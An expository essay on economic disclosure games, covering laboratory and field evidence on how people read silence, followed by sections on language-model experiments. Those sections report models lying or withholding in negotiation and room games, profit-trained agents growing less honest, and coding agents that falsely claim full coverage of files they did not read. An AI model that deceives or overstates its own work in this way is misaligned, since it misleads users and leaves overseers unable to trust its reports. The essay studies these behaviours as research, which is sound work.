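Unraveling can also fail because some receivers see nothing suspicious in silence. Suppose that every sender has evidence, that showing it is free, and that the type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A share n of receivers are naive and guess 1/2 after silence. The others know the disclosure threshold, t, and guess t/2. A sender cannot tell which kind of receiver it faces, so at the threshold it must be indifferent between showing t and accepting the average of the two guesses:

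t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n / (1 + n).

If a quarter of receivers are naive, the lowest fifth of types stay silent. For example, a silent sender of type 0.15 gets a guess of 0.5 from a naive receiver and 0.1 from anyone else. The average is 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the sender would get by disclosing. If half of receivers are naive, the lowest third of types stay silent. Types above 0.5 disclose no matter how many receivers are naive, because nobody guesses more than 0.5 after silence.

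A few naive receivers reduce disclosure much less than a few senders without evidence do. If one receiver in a hundred is naive, only the lowest 1% of types stay silent. In Dye's model, one sender in a hundred without evidence keeps all types below 0.09 silent. As other senders disclose, those without evidence make up a growing share of the silent group, which keeps receivers' guess about silent senders from falling as far, whereas the share of naive receivers stays the same.

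Naive receivers also reduce how much the others learn. When a quarter of receivers are naive, a receiver who reasons correctly learns from silence only that the type is below 0.2, rather than the exact type.

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) defined a more general version of the mistake, in which players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures the error. A *cursed* receiver believes that with probability χ all types stay silent equally often, and that with probability 1 − χ they behave as they really do. The receiver's guess after silence is therefore a weighted average of the naive guess, with weight χ, and the correct one. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays after overlooking what the other bidders' low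 bids imply about the item's value.

If every receiver is cursed to the same degree, the threshold is χ / (1 + χ), the same formula as before. Average guesses alone therefore can't show whether everyone is slightly cursed or a few people are completely naive. An earlier version of the paper, *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2002), derives the mirror image of this threshold result for politicians who want voters to guess low.

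### The five-number experiment

Jin and colleagues ran the five-type game as an experiment, and its results are the most direct evidence on how people read silence. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds with anonymous, changing partners. Some kept the same role throughout, and others switched between sender and receiver at random. One group got feedback after each round, including the true number and the receiver's guess.

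| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who disclosed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average true number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
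| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Most, but not all, of the predicted unraveling occurred. Senders disclosed more than 90% of 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of 2s across the three groups, where the theory predicts 100%. Receivers treated silence as bad news, since they guessed below 3, which a fully naive receiver would have guessed. But without feedback their guesses were still about half a point too high.

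Always guessing 1 would have been a mistake too. In the group with fixed roles, about half of the silent senders had a 1 and about a third had a 2, so that guess would have been 0.73 too low on average.

If each receiver guessed either 3 or the true average of 1.73, 40% would have to be naive and guess 3 to produce the average guess of 2.24. The same calculation gives 16% for the group with feedback. These figures count confused people as naive, because random guesses also average 3. After allowing for confusion and generosity toward the sender, Jin and colleagues estimated that naive beliefs had a weight of between 4% and 59% in the fixed-role group and between 0.1% and 14% in the group with feedback. The ranges are wide partly because receivers could guess only in half-units, so many different beliefs lead to the same guess. Most individual estimates were close to either no naivete or complete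 naivete, which fits a mixture of two kinds of people better than a population in which everyone is equally cursed.

If 40% of receivers are naive, types 1 and 2 staying silent can be an equilibrium. The other receivers guess 1.5, so the average guess is 2.1, which means type 2 does better by staying silent and type 3 does better by disclosing. Only type 1 staying silent can also be an equilibrium, because the average guess is then 1.8 and type 2 does better by disclosing.

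#### Did senders know what they were doing?

Senders' choices were close to the best available. In the group with fixed roles, receivers guessed 2.20 on average when a sender disclosed a 2 and 2.24 when the sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did about equally well by disclosing it or staying silent. Across the three groups, senders earned about 5 to 7% less than they could have, given how receivers behaved. Receivers lost 10 to 13% when facing silence.

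After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked people who had played as senders what receivers had guessed after silence. Without feedback, their answers averaged 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, both close to what receivers had actually guessed. With feedback, their answers averaged 1.62, well below receivers' actual average of 1.90 for the whole session but close to their average of 1.50 in the last 15 rounds. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their answers.

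Receivers understood senders less well. Without feedback, they thought senders had disclosed 27 to 28% of 2s, when the true figure was 42 to 43%. With feedback, they thought it was 32%, when it was 50%. They also underestimated how often senders disclosed 3s, so they thought silent senders had 2s and 3s more often than they did. In two of the groups, largely the same people played both roles, and they anticipated receivers well as senders but misjudged senders as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it involves hypothetical thinking. The sender can compare its number with the receiver's likely guess, while the receiver has to consider what a sender would have done with each possible number.

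#### Was it really naivete?

Some receivers guessed wrong even when the sender disclosed the number, such as guessing above 1 when shown a 1. From such errors, Jin and colleagues estimated that 5% to 11% of receivers' guesses were random, after excluding a few people who got most disclosed numbers wrong, and that concern for the sender's earnings affected about 4%. Neither random guessing nor concern for the sender was common enough to explain the guesses receivers made after silence.

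Further tests examined other explanations for why receivers guess too high after silence. The online appendix by Jin and colleagues describes sessions at New York University with 212 more people, who guessed 2.08 on average after silence when the true average was 1.63. In one follow-up task, 26 participants guessed again when no sender's earnings were at stake. If kindness toward senders had raised the original guesses, the new guesses should have been lower, but they were slightly higher. In another task, participants' willingness to take risks had no clear relation to their guesses. Both tests were small. In the Harvard sessions, multiplying the stakes by ten did not significantly reduce receivers' losses.

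A version with ten numbers gave a similar result. The 84 participants, who received no feedback, disclosed 13% of 1s, 41% of 3s, 71% of 4s and about 90% or more of every number from 6 up. After silence, receivers guessed an average of 3.42, but the true average was 2.62. The error was about 9% of the range of numbers, compared with 12% in the five-number game under the same conditions.

#### What made receivers more skeptical?

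Receivers guessed much more accurately when they saw the true number after each round. In the group with feedback, the average guess after silence fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Senders responded by disclosing two-thirds of 2s and every 3 in the last five rounds. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers' average error did not shrink (0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15).

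This fits an explanation Eyster and Rabin offer for why such mistakes last. Someone who plays a game repeatedly can see how often others stay silent, but without ever seeing what the silent players knew, they can't learn how silence relates to that knowledge.

But providing that information in a table didn't work. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had disclosed each number, then had them play five more rounds. Guesses after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group with it, and neither change was statistically significant. The VoxEU article, which summarized an early version of the study, had reported that such a table improved guesses and recommended it as a practical policy, but the revised results don't support that advice. People seem to learn what silence means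 more easily from their own errors than from a table.

### Earlier experiments with markets

Jin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with a much older experiment. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) found that buyers behaved largely as if they assumed the worst about withheld information, though this took time to emerge. The experiment was inspired by film distributors, who often auctioned the right to show a film before theater owners could see it.

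Eyster and Rabin describe the design and reanalyze the data. Each of four sellers had an item worth between 1 and 125 cents to any of four buyers. Each seller knew their item's value and could reveal it truthfully or conceal it before the buyers bid. Three groups of undergraduates played a total of 60 rounds.

Sellers concealed 85 of the 240 items, or 35%. These items were worth 31 cents on average, but the winning bids averaged 39 cents. Sellers concealed 43 of the 44 items worth less than 25 cents, about half of those worth 25 to 49 cents, and only 8% of those worth 50 cents or more. From the eleventh round on, they concealed 27% of items. These concealed items were worth 23 cents on average and sold for an average of 27 cents. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ at 0.44 overall and 0.27 in the later rounds.

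The two experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, sellers or senders with good evidence nearly always disclosed it, those with poor evidence often hid it, and buyers or receivers overestimated what was hidden. Senders in the five-number game stayed silent in 33 to 38% of rounds, about as often as the sellers did. But a fifth of the senders could have stayed silent even in equilibrium, because senders of type 1 gain nothing by disclosing. In the auctions, the only sellers with no reason to reveal an item's value were those whose item was worth 1 cent.

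Auctions are also a harsh test of buyers' reasoning, because the most optimistic buyer wins. If a quarter of all buyers are naive, a random group of four has a 68% chance of including at least one. In one of the three groups, one person won 16 of 20 auctions for concealed items in the later rounds, bidding 35 cents on average. Competition between buyers may therefore increase the reward for silence, and it makes the gradual unraveling in this experiment more impressive.

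Later experiments varied other premises. Ronald King and David Wallin in 1991, and John Dickhaut and colleagues in 2003, let sellers sometimes lack information. There was less unraveling when buyers had more reason to think that a seller had no information, as Dye's model predicts. In 2015, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann found that people in the role of workers disclosed little even though a computer set the wages, so the failure came from the workers rather than from naive employers. Li and Schipper, by contrast, found a good deal of unraveling when senders could be vague, and their participants reasoned through many steps.

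Eyster and Rabin also applied their model to an experiment about jury voting. They estimated χ at only 0.10 and called the support for cursed beliefs in those data very weak. A person's χ therefore probably varies from one kind of game to another.

### Vague statements

Outside the laboratory, a sender with mediocre evidence can usually say something vague but true instead of disclosing everything or staying silent. For example, a college that ranks tenth can call itself a top-ten college. A skeptical reader assumes that it ranks tenth, but a naive one may place it near the middle of the top ten. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) asked whether people are better off when senders may make vague statements like this or when they must either be exact or stay silent.

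In their model, which builds on one by Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler, a naive receiver guesses the middle of whatever range the sender states. With types between 0 and 1, a sender of type t then does best to say "at least t". A sophisticated receiver correctly guesses t, while a naive receiver guesses halfway between t and 1.

Suppose again that a quarter of receivers are naive. The average squared errors under the two rules are:

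| | Vague statements allowed | Exact evidence or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive receivers | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Other receivers | 0 | 0.0007 |
| All receivers | 0.021 | 0.009 |

When vague statements are allowed, naive receivers are no more accurate than if they had heard nothing and always guessed 1/2. They learn that the type is at least t, but senders choose their statements so that the resulting guess is too high. An exactness rule leads more senders to stay silent, but it helps naive receivers much more than it hurts sophisticated ones. Deversi and colleagues proved that the rule improves average accuracy in their model whatever the share of naive receivers.

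In their experiment, types were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and participants played 15 rounds and learned their earnings after each one. The model predicts that senders who can be vague will state a range from their own number up to 5, and most often they stated a range close to that. Under the exactness rule, senders mostly disclosed high numbers and hid low ones. Receivers again fell into two groups, and the naive ones made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant over all senders, because a few people failed to disclose a 5, but it was significant among senders who behaved sensibly, which Deversi and colleagues consider a better guide to how companies act. As in the five-number game, receivers became more skeptical with experience.

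This evidence supports rules that some organizations already use. The German consumer tester Stiftung Warentest, for example, gives products both an exact mark and a vague label such as "very good", and does not let companies advertise the label without the mark.

### When the truth is unwelcome

The receivers in these experiments had no reason to hope for any particular number, but Hagenbach and Saucet gave some receivers such a reason in *Motivated Skepticism* (2025). An earlier version of the paper (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) describes an online experiment with 464 people, who all first solved puzzles from an intelligence test. Each receiver then played ten games about a number from 1 to 5, without feedback. For some receivers, the number was their own rank on the test in a group of five, with 1 the best. For others, it was a meaningless rank. Senders saw only a "secret number" in both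 cases, so they could not have been trying to flatter or spare anyone.

Senders could state a range of numbers, but it had to include the true one. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and others when the receiver guessed low. Suppose a sender who wants a low guess states the range 1 to 3. The skeptical guess is 3, because a sender with a 1 or a 2 would have ruled out the 3. If the number is the receiver's own test rank, 3 is also the least flattering guess in that range.

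Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess that followed a vague statement on a scale from 0, the guess within the stated range that most favored the sender, to 1, the skeptical guess.

| Sender wants | Meaning of the number | Skeptical conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high guess | None | Neutral | 0.64 |
| A high guess | Receiver's test rank | Flattering | 0.69 |
| A low guess | None | Neutral | 0.58 |
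| A low guess | Receiver's test rank | Unflattering | 0.47 |

The drop from 0.58 to 0.47 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 was not. So people were less skeptical when skepticism meant thinking badly of themselves, but not clearly more skeptical when it meant thinking well of themselves. The effect was stronger when the skeptical guess was a very low rank, and it was not simply due to confident people sticking to their earlier opinion of themselves.

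The flattering case shows that thinking about their own intelligence did not stop people from reasoning correctly. They could make the inference but tended not to when they disliked the conclusion. More able receivers also scored higher, by about 0.02 for each additional puzzle they had solved out of 15.

Many buyers have similar hopes. A consumer who wants to believe a product is ethically made has a reason not to ask why the label is vague. This may matter more in markets than in the laboratory, because a seller who knows what buyers hope for can choose what to leave vague.

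### What can field data show?

In the field, researchers can often see who discloses but not what buyers believe about those who don't, so the same pattern of disclosure can have quite different causes. Each row of this table uses the uniform model with a different cause, chosen so that senders hide evidence of exactly the same types in every row.

| Cause of silence | Types that hide evidence | Average guess after silence | True average of silent senders |
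|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of receivers are naive | Below 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Disclosure costs 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6.25% of senders have no evidence | Below 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only naive buyers overestimate silent sellers as a group. To detect naivete, a researcher therefore has to compare what buyers expected with what they got. Even this comparison can mislead if the researcher leaves out silent sellers who had no evidence. Buyers in the third row will then seem too generous as well, although their guesses are as good as possible.

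Partial disclosure makes the comparison even harder. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a paper reporting a laboratory experiment on this problem, gives the example of a company that sells in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. Investors may conclude that Boston is doing worse than New York, but only if they know that the company operates in Boston.

#### Films withheld from critics

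Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Jin and colleagues report that a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that studios do this with their weaker films, and that audiences do not fully infer that such films tend to be worse.

Of the four field studies, this one comes closest to isolating naivete. A studio about to release a film has a film to show, so missing evidence can't plausibly explain why it doesn't screen the film for critics. A screening also presumably costs little compared with making and marketing the film. Ticket sales give some indication of what audiences expected, and researchers can compare that with the film's quality once reviews appear.

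But some people may never notice that a film has no reviews, which is different from noticing and failing to infer that it is probably bad. Fans of a genre may also enjoy films that critics dislike. Either could keep ticket sales up without anyone misjudging the studio's motives, so the result is good evidence that silence is profitable but weaker evidence of why.

#### Fat in salad dressing

Salad dressing producers did not volunteer the fat content when it was high, according to Deversi and colleagues' summary of a 2000 study by Alan Mathios. Many other foods also had no nutrition label until the law required one.

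Missing evidence is again unlikely to explain the silence, because a producer can have its own recipe tested. The cost of labeling is harder to rule out. It may be small per bottle, but so is the gain from disclosing when a product is only slightly better than other unlabeled ones. Shoppers also don't all agree on the worst case, since some may prefer a richer dressing.

A labeling law can change sales even if shoppers had not been naive. Suppose they had correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabeled dressings. The new labels would still move sales from the fattiest of these to the leanest, because shoppers could now tell them apart. A fall in sales of the previously unlabeled dressings as a group would be evidence of naivete, after allowing for other changes at the same time.

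#### Health plans without accreditation

According to Deversi and colleagues, a 2005 study by Ginger Zhe Jin found that low-quality health maintenance organizations, a type of American health insurance plan, did not obtain independent accreditation. Unraveling would produce this pattern at an intermediate stage, but we can learn little from it about whether customers are naive.

Accreditation takes money and effort, and a plan that never applies has no certificate to withhold. It may not have applied because of the cost, because it preferred not to find out how it would do, or because it believed customers wouldn't care. Telling these reasons apart would require data on what customers thought of unaccredited plans and how good those plans were. The number of accredited plans alone is consistent with fully rational customers.

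#### Restaurants that do not post their grades

Restaurant hygiene grades avoid some of these problems. The owner already has the evidence, and putting a card in the window costs almost nothing. Yet many restaurants did not post their grades unless they had to, as Jin and colleagues note, citing a 2018 study by Benjamin Bederson and others.

Diners' naivety could explain why restaurants with poor grades don't post them, but not why some restaurants with an A don't, since better-than-average restaurants gain by disclosing however many diners are naive. The silence of good restaurants must have another cause, such as the reputation effect that Harbaugh and To described, or owners not having thought about posting their grade. The title of Bederson and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete Disclosure: Evidence of Signaling and Countersignaling*, points toward reputation.

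Diners nevertheless cannot easily learn what it means when a restaurant posts no grade. Jin and colleagues contrast a kitchen's cleanliness with the crunchiness of a breakfast cereal, which buyers discover as soon as they eat it. A diner who leaves a dirty restaurant feeling fine never finds out the grade, and so gets none of the feedback that made receivers in the laboratory more skeptical.

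## How do language models withhold evidence and read silence?

No one appears to have published a version of Jin and colleagues' five-number game with language models as players. It would be simple to run, with one model as the sender and another as the receiver. Existing experiments with language models each change at least one premise of the disclosure game.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) closely follows a different classic game, the cheap talk of Crawford and Sobel. Eight models played the sender, who wants a slightly higher action than the receiver does. With a gap of 0.12 between the two preferred actions, a sender can credibly convey only which of two intervals contains the type. The models were far more precise, mostly stating the exact type plus the gap. When the gap was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

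The senders gained nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver was a statistical program fitted to their messages and it subtracted the constant they added. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, models that reason before answering stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models can be strategically vague but are not inclined to be. That number is part of the solution, though, so the models might not have worked out the strategy without it.

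*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on Bayesian reasoning by receivers. Language models played the role of a court and received evidence from historical London trials. The larger models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule. But a program presented the evidence in a fixed order and had shown all of it by the end of each case, so the models never had to interpret missing evidence.

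### A game with checkable claims

MixTalk, a game that Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) introduced in *Verification Required*, comes closer to a disclosure game because the sender can leave things out and the receiver can check some of what the sender says. The sender knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. In one version, the sender represents a job applicant with attributes such as a coding test score and teamwork skill, and the receiver represents the employer and has to estimate every attribute. Other versions involve insurance claims and used cars.

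The sender may make claims about any of the attributes or none, and adds a short statement in ordinary language. Each claim reduces its reward. The receiver can give up some of its own reward to check half of the attributes, but only a few times per game, and some of the checks are unreliable. If a reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion. For some attributes the sender earns more when the receiver's estimate is higher, and for the rest when the estimate is correct. Both sides know which attributes are which.

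Five models played both roles in every pairing, with 90 games per pairing at each size. The table's ratings combine both sizes, and higher is better. Omission is the share of attributes the sender left out, weighted by their importance to the sender.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Omission, 12 attributes | Omission, 24 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
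| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Mahmud and colleagues describe skill at sending and receiving as "largely inverse". This pattern holds only among the four models that reason before answering, where the two better senders were the two worse receivers. The fifth model, GPT-4.1 mini, does not reason before answering and came last in both roles. When it is included, the two rankings are almost unrelated.

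Grok and Kimi left out little in the small games, but they often lied instead, both about attributes the receiver could check and about those it could not. Gemini left out about half. Mahmud and colleagues attribute its poor results as a sender to this silence, which they say made receivers more pessimistic and more skeptical. However, GPT-4.1 mini omitted just as much in the small games and earned slightly more. Gemini's weak arguments may have hurt it more than its omissions did. Its written statements scored about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while the other models' scored nearly 4.

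Grok, as sender, and GPT-5 mini, as receiver, also played under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could not check them, lying increased sharply. When the receiver saw the true value of any attribute the sender mentioned, lying largely stopped, and Grok left out unfavorable attributes instead. Costly disclosure would produce the same pattern.

The receiver's behavior is harder to reconcile with the theory. An omission should look worse when the sender could have proved a good value, but GPT-5 mini was least pessimistic about omitted attributes when it could see whether every claim was true, and most pessimistic when it could check nothing. Checking was not the only difference, however, because claims were free under the no-checking rules. A sender there could not have omitted an attribute to save the cost of a claim, so the receiver had more reason for suspicion.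 The comparison also involved only one pair of models.

### What does the pessimism score measure?

Mahmud and colleagues measured how receivers treated omissions with a *pessimism* score. For each attribute that the sender left out, they subtracted the receiver's guess from the attribute's average before any message, and multiplied the difference by the attribute's importance to the receiver. The score is the sum over all the omitted attributes:

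pessimism = Σ weight × (prior average − guess).

A receiver scores 0 if it is naive and above 0 if it is skeptical. In the small games, Grok scored 0.10, Kimi 0.08, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 0.05 each, and GPT-4.1 mini 0.03. In the large games, Gemini scored 0.00, Kimi −0.01 and GPT-4.1 mini −0.02.

Judging by these numbers, the receivers seem to have been weakly skeptical in the small games and not at all in the large ones. But the score is a sum, so it also depends on how much the senders left out. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and that every prior average is 0.5. A receiver that assumed the worst about every omitted attribute would then score half of the omitted weight. Senders omitted 28% of the weight on average in the small games and 59% in the large ones, so the highest possible scores would be roughly 0.14 and 0.30. By this standard, Grok was fairly skeptical in the small games,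 while three receivers ignored large omissions in the large ones. If the scores instead use the original scale from 0 to 4, the maximum is four times as high and even Grok was only weakly skeptical.

A more serious problem is that the receivers were told to estimate an unclaimed attribute from its relation to other attributes and from any checks, and to use the prior value if they had no relevant information. A model could take this as an instruction to be naive, so a low score may show that it followed its prompt rather than that it failed to see why a sender would stay silent.

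A good receiver would not assume the worst in this game. Each claim lowers the sender's payoff, so a sender may leave out an average value because mentioning it would gain too little. A sender that wants the estimate to be correct has no reason to hide low values in particular. Many attributes are also correlated, so a receiver that learns a used car has an excellent service record may sensibly guess that it is reliable even though the seller left reliability out. This inference raises the guess and lowers the pessimism score, however the receiver interpreted the omission.

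The score does not compare the receiver's guesses with the values that senders withheld. A receiver that guesses slightly below the prior average could be too trusting, too suspicious or exactly right, depending on those values.

In the small games, models that omitted less as senders were more pessimistic about omissions as receivers, with one tie in each measure. This does fit the theory, because a model that expects silence to be read as bad news would behave this way in both roles. With five models, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

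### Do models trust what others tell them?

A receiver can also be naive about what a sender says. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models bargain over everyday goods such as a bag of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. For up to six rounds, they exchanged messages and made simultaneous offers, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that the other side's fell within.

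Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. It also rated the uninformed side's credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The five models in the study averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty and between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity. An informed agent that only withheld its limit would have scored 2 for honesty, so these agents were generally less honest than that.

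Agents did not gain from misleading the other side. With GPT-5.2 in both roles, an uninformed buyer got 66% of the available gain and an uninformed seller got 62%. The uninformed side also did better with the other four models, contrary to the usual prediction of bargaining theory. Uninformed agents assumed that the other side's limit was favorable to them, and in about two-thirds of games they opened with an offer beyond what the other side could accept. The informed side then conceded more than it would have if both sides had been fully informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to a commitment to a tough position. The credulity score therefore measures how trusting an agent's replies were, not how much its trust hurt its results.

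The study then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gain. The reward had no term for honesty or deception.

- When only the buyer learned, it moved the price in its favor by 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35.
- When only the seller learned, the price moved by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With the second method, the average price was higher than the buyer's own limit, so buyers were losing money.
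- When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, sellers became less honest and fewer games ended in a deal.

When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers trained against a dishonest seller scored about 0.15 higher for credulity, whereas feedback taught people in the five-number game to be skeptical. The training rewarded profit, not accurate estimates of the seller's limit, so a buyer could do well by making tough offers without learning to interpret what the seller said. This result comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off. A second model that rated the same games gave different absolute scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

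The messages in this game are cheap talk, since neither side can prove its limit. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models trust unsupported statements and what they learn when only profit counts. It doesn't test whether a seller with proof would show it, or whether a buyer would ask why a seller hadn't shown any.

### Can a model notice what is missing?

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) describes an experiment in which the only evidence was what a text left out. One model received a secret word and wrote a short story without using it. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written for different secret words and had to pick the one written for a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

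When models were told only not to mention or hint at a secret word, five of seven gave it away through their choice of subject, and guessers were right 64% to 79% of the time. One model, given the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told more strictly to avoid anything associated with the word, models wrote about something conspicuously different. For example, a model hiding "patience" described a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway.

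Guessers then did worse than chance, because they looked for the story that resembled the word and the writer had made sure its own story did not. Holtzman and West tried telling the guesser to look for "conspicuous absences" and for topics the writer seemed to avoid. The last column of the table shows how often a guesser would have been right if it had always reversed its original answer.

| Model | Ordinary guesser | Told to look for absences | Ordinary answers reversed |
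|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 30.3% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.0% | 59.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 42.9% | 91.2% |
| Llama 4 | 26.7% | 38.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.0% | 34.3% | 74.0% |

The hint helped every model, though it hardly helped DeepSeek, and only Grok and Opus ended up better than chance. The reversed answers show that most of the stories contained much more information than the guessers found. In the extreme case, GPT-5.4's stories avoided their secrets so thoroughly that choosing the less similar word would have been right 91% of the time. Most of these models could therefore compare a story with a word, but did not draw the correct conclusion from a poor match even when prompted to consider it.

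Knowing what might be missing makes absences much easier to interpret. When guessers had to name the word themselves, with up to 20 attempts, strict avoidance cut their successes from 45 in 210 to 2 in 210. Without a candidate word, the word left out of a story about a speeding driver could be almost anything. The receiver in a disclosure game is more like a guesser who has a candidate word, because it knows what evidence the sender might hold.

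Short jokes didn't reveal the secret word, because several models told the same joke whatever the word was. Opus used a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. But nobody in this experiment had anything to gain by being believed, and a secret word is neither good nor bad news. The results therefore show whether models can detect that something is missing, but not whether they consider the sender's motive for leaving it out.

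### What changes when others know that evidence exists?

In Dye's model, senders disclose more when the receiver thinks it more likely that they have evidence. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, ran a game with a similar change in what the other players know. Four models have to spread out over four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to a player who finds it alone, and the fourth is a "death room" where a player loses a point. Only one player knows which room that is, and in the basic version the others don't know that anyone has this information.

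Eight models each played the informed role 49 times. The informed model was deceptive in 73% of these games, a category that includes staying silent as well as lying. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, while Claude Opus 5 usually went further and proposed the death room to another player. Each player was instructed to maximize its score, and the informed one was told that its knowledge was secret, so withholding was a sensible way to play.

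In a second version, every player learned that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% of games to none for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. By contrast, warning the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the behavior of only one model.

The direction of this effect agrees with Dye's model, but it arose partly through conversation. Casey and colleagues think that the uninformed players pressed the informed one harder to share what it knew. Silence is enough to hide evidence in Dye's model, but a player who is questioned directly may have to claim ignorance to hide it, and some models lied. The number of games with false statements about the rooms or the player's own knowledge rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed player denied knowing anything.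 Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42 games.

Players in this game cannot verify any claim, so even a truthful warning is cheap talk, and the other players often doubted it. In the basic version, uninformed players who openly questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not. When players knew that somebody had the information, they listened, and only one of the 229 games with an honest informed player ended with another player in the death room. Knowing that evidence existed therefore made disclosure more common and more believable.

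### Does no mention of a gap mean that there is no gap?

Outside games, withholding matters most when an AI system reports on its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called OverclaimBench. Coding agents (language models that can open files and run commands) reviewed collections of files for tasks such as auditing security or checking mathematical proofs. All of the files could fit in the model's working memory, and the researchers prompted the agent to report how it had scoped the review.

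The recorded commands show which files each agent opened. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. Another model then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had covered. Of the reports from the 774 incomplete runs, 152 disclosed the gap, 213 did not mention it and 409 claimed that the agent had read everything.

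What should a user conclude when a report admits no gap? If agents reliably admitted their gaps, it would be good news. A claim of full coverage does not change the question much, since it is as easy to make as a restaurant's boast about its kitchen. Counting both kinds of report together, 988 runs contained no admission, and 622 of them were incomplete. Bayes' rule gives

P(gap | no admission) = P(no admission | gap) × P(gap) / P(no admission) = (0.804 × 0.679) / 0.867 = 0.630.

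When an agent admits no gap, the chance that its review has one falls only from 67.9% to 63.0%, assuming that no agent with a complete review wrongly reported a gap. A user who took the lack of an admission to mean that the review was complete would be wrong in 63% of cases, and a user who always assumed a gap would be wrong in 37%.

The more often an agent admits its gaps, the more a user can infer when it admits none. The same calculation therefore gives different results for different models.

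| Model | Gaps the agent admitted | Chance of a gap in any run | Chance of a gap after no admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 61% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35% | 60% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 59% | 58% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 68% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol left gaps in their work about equally often, but only with Opus was the absence of an admission some evidence that the work was complete. At the overall rate of incomplete work, agents would have to admit about 95% of their gaps for the chance of a gap to fall to 10% when a report contains no admission.

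An explicit claim of full coverage is not reassuring either. Smyth and colleagues did not record how many of the 366 complete runs claimed full coverage, but even if all of them did, 409 of the 775 claims (53%) would be false. If fewer did, the share would be higher.

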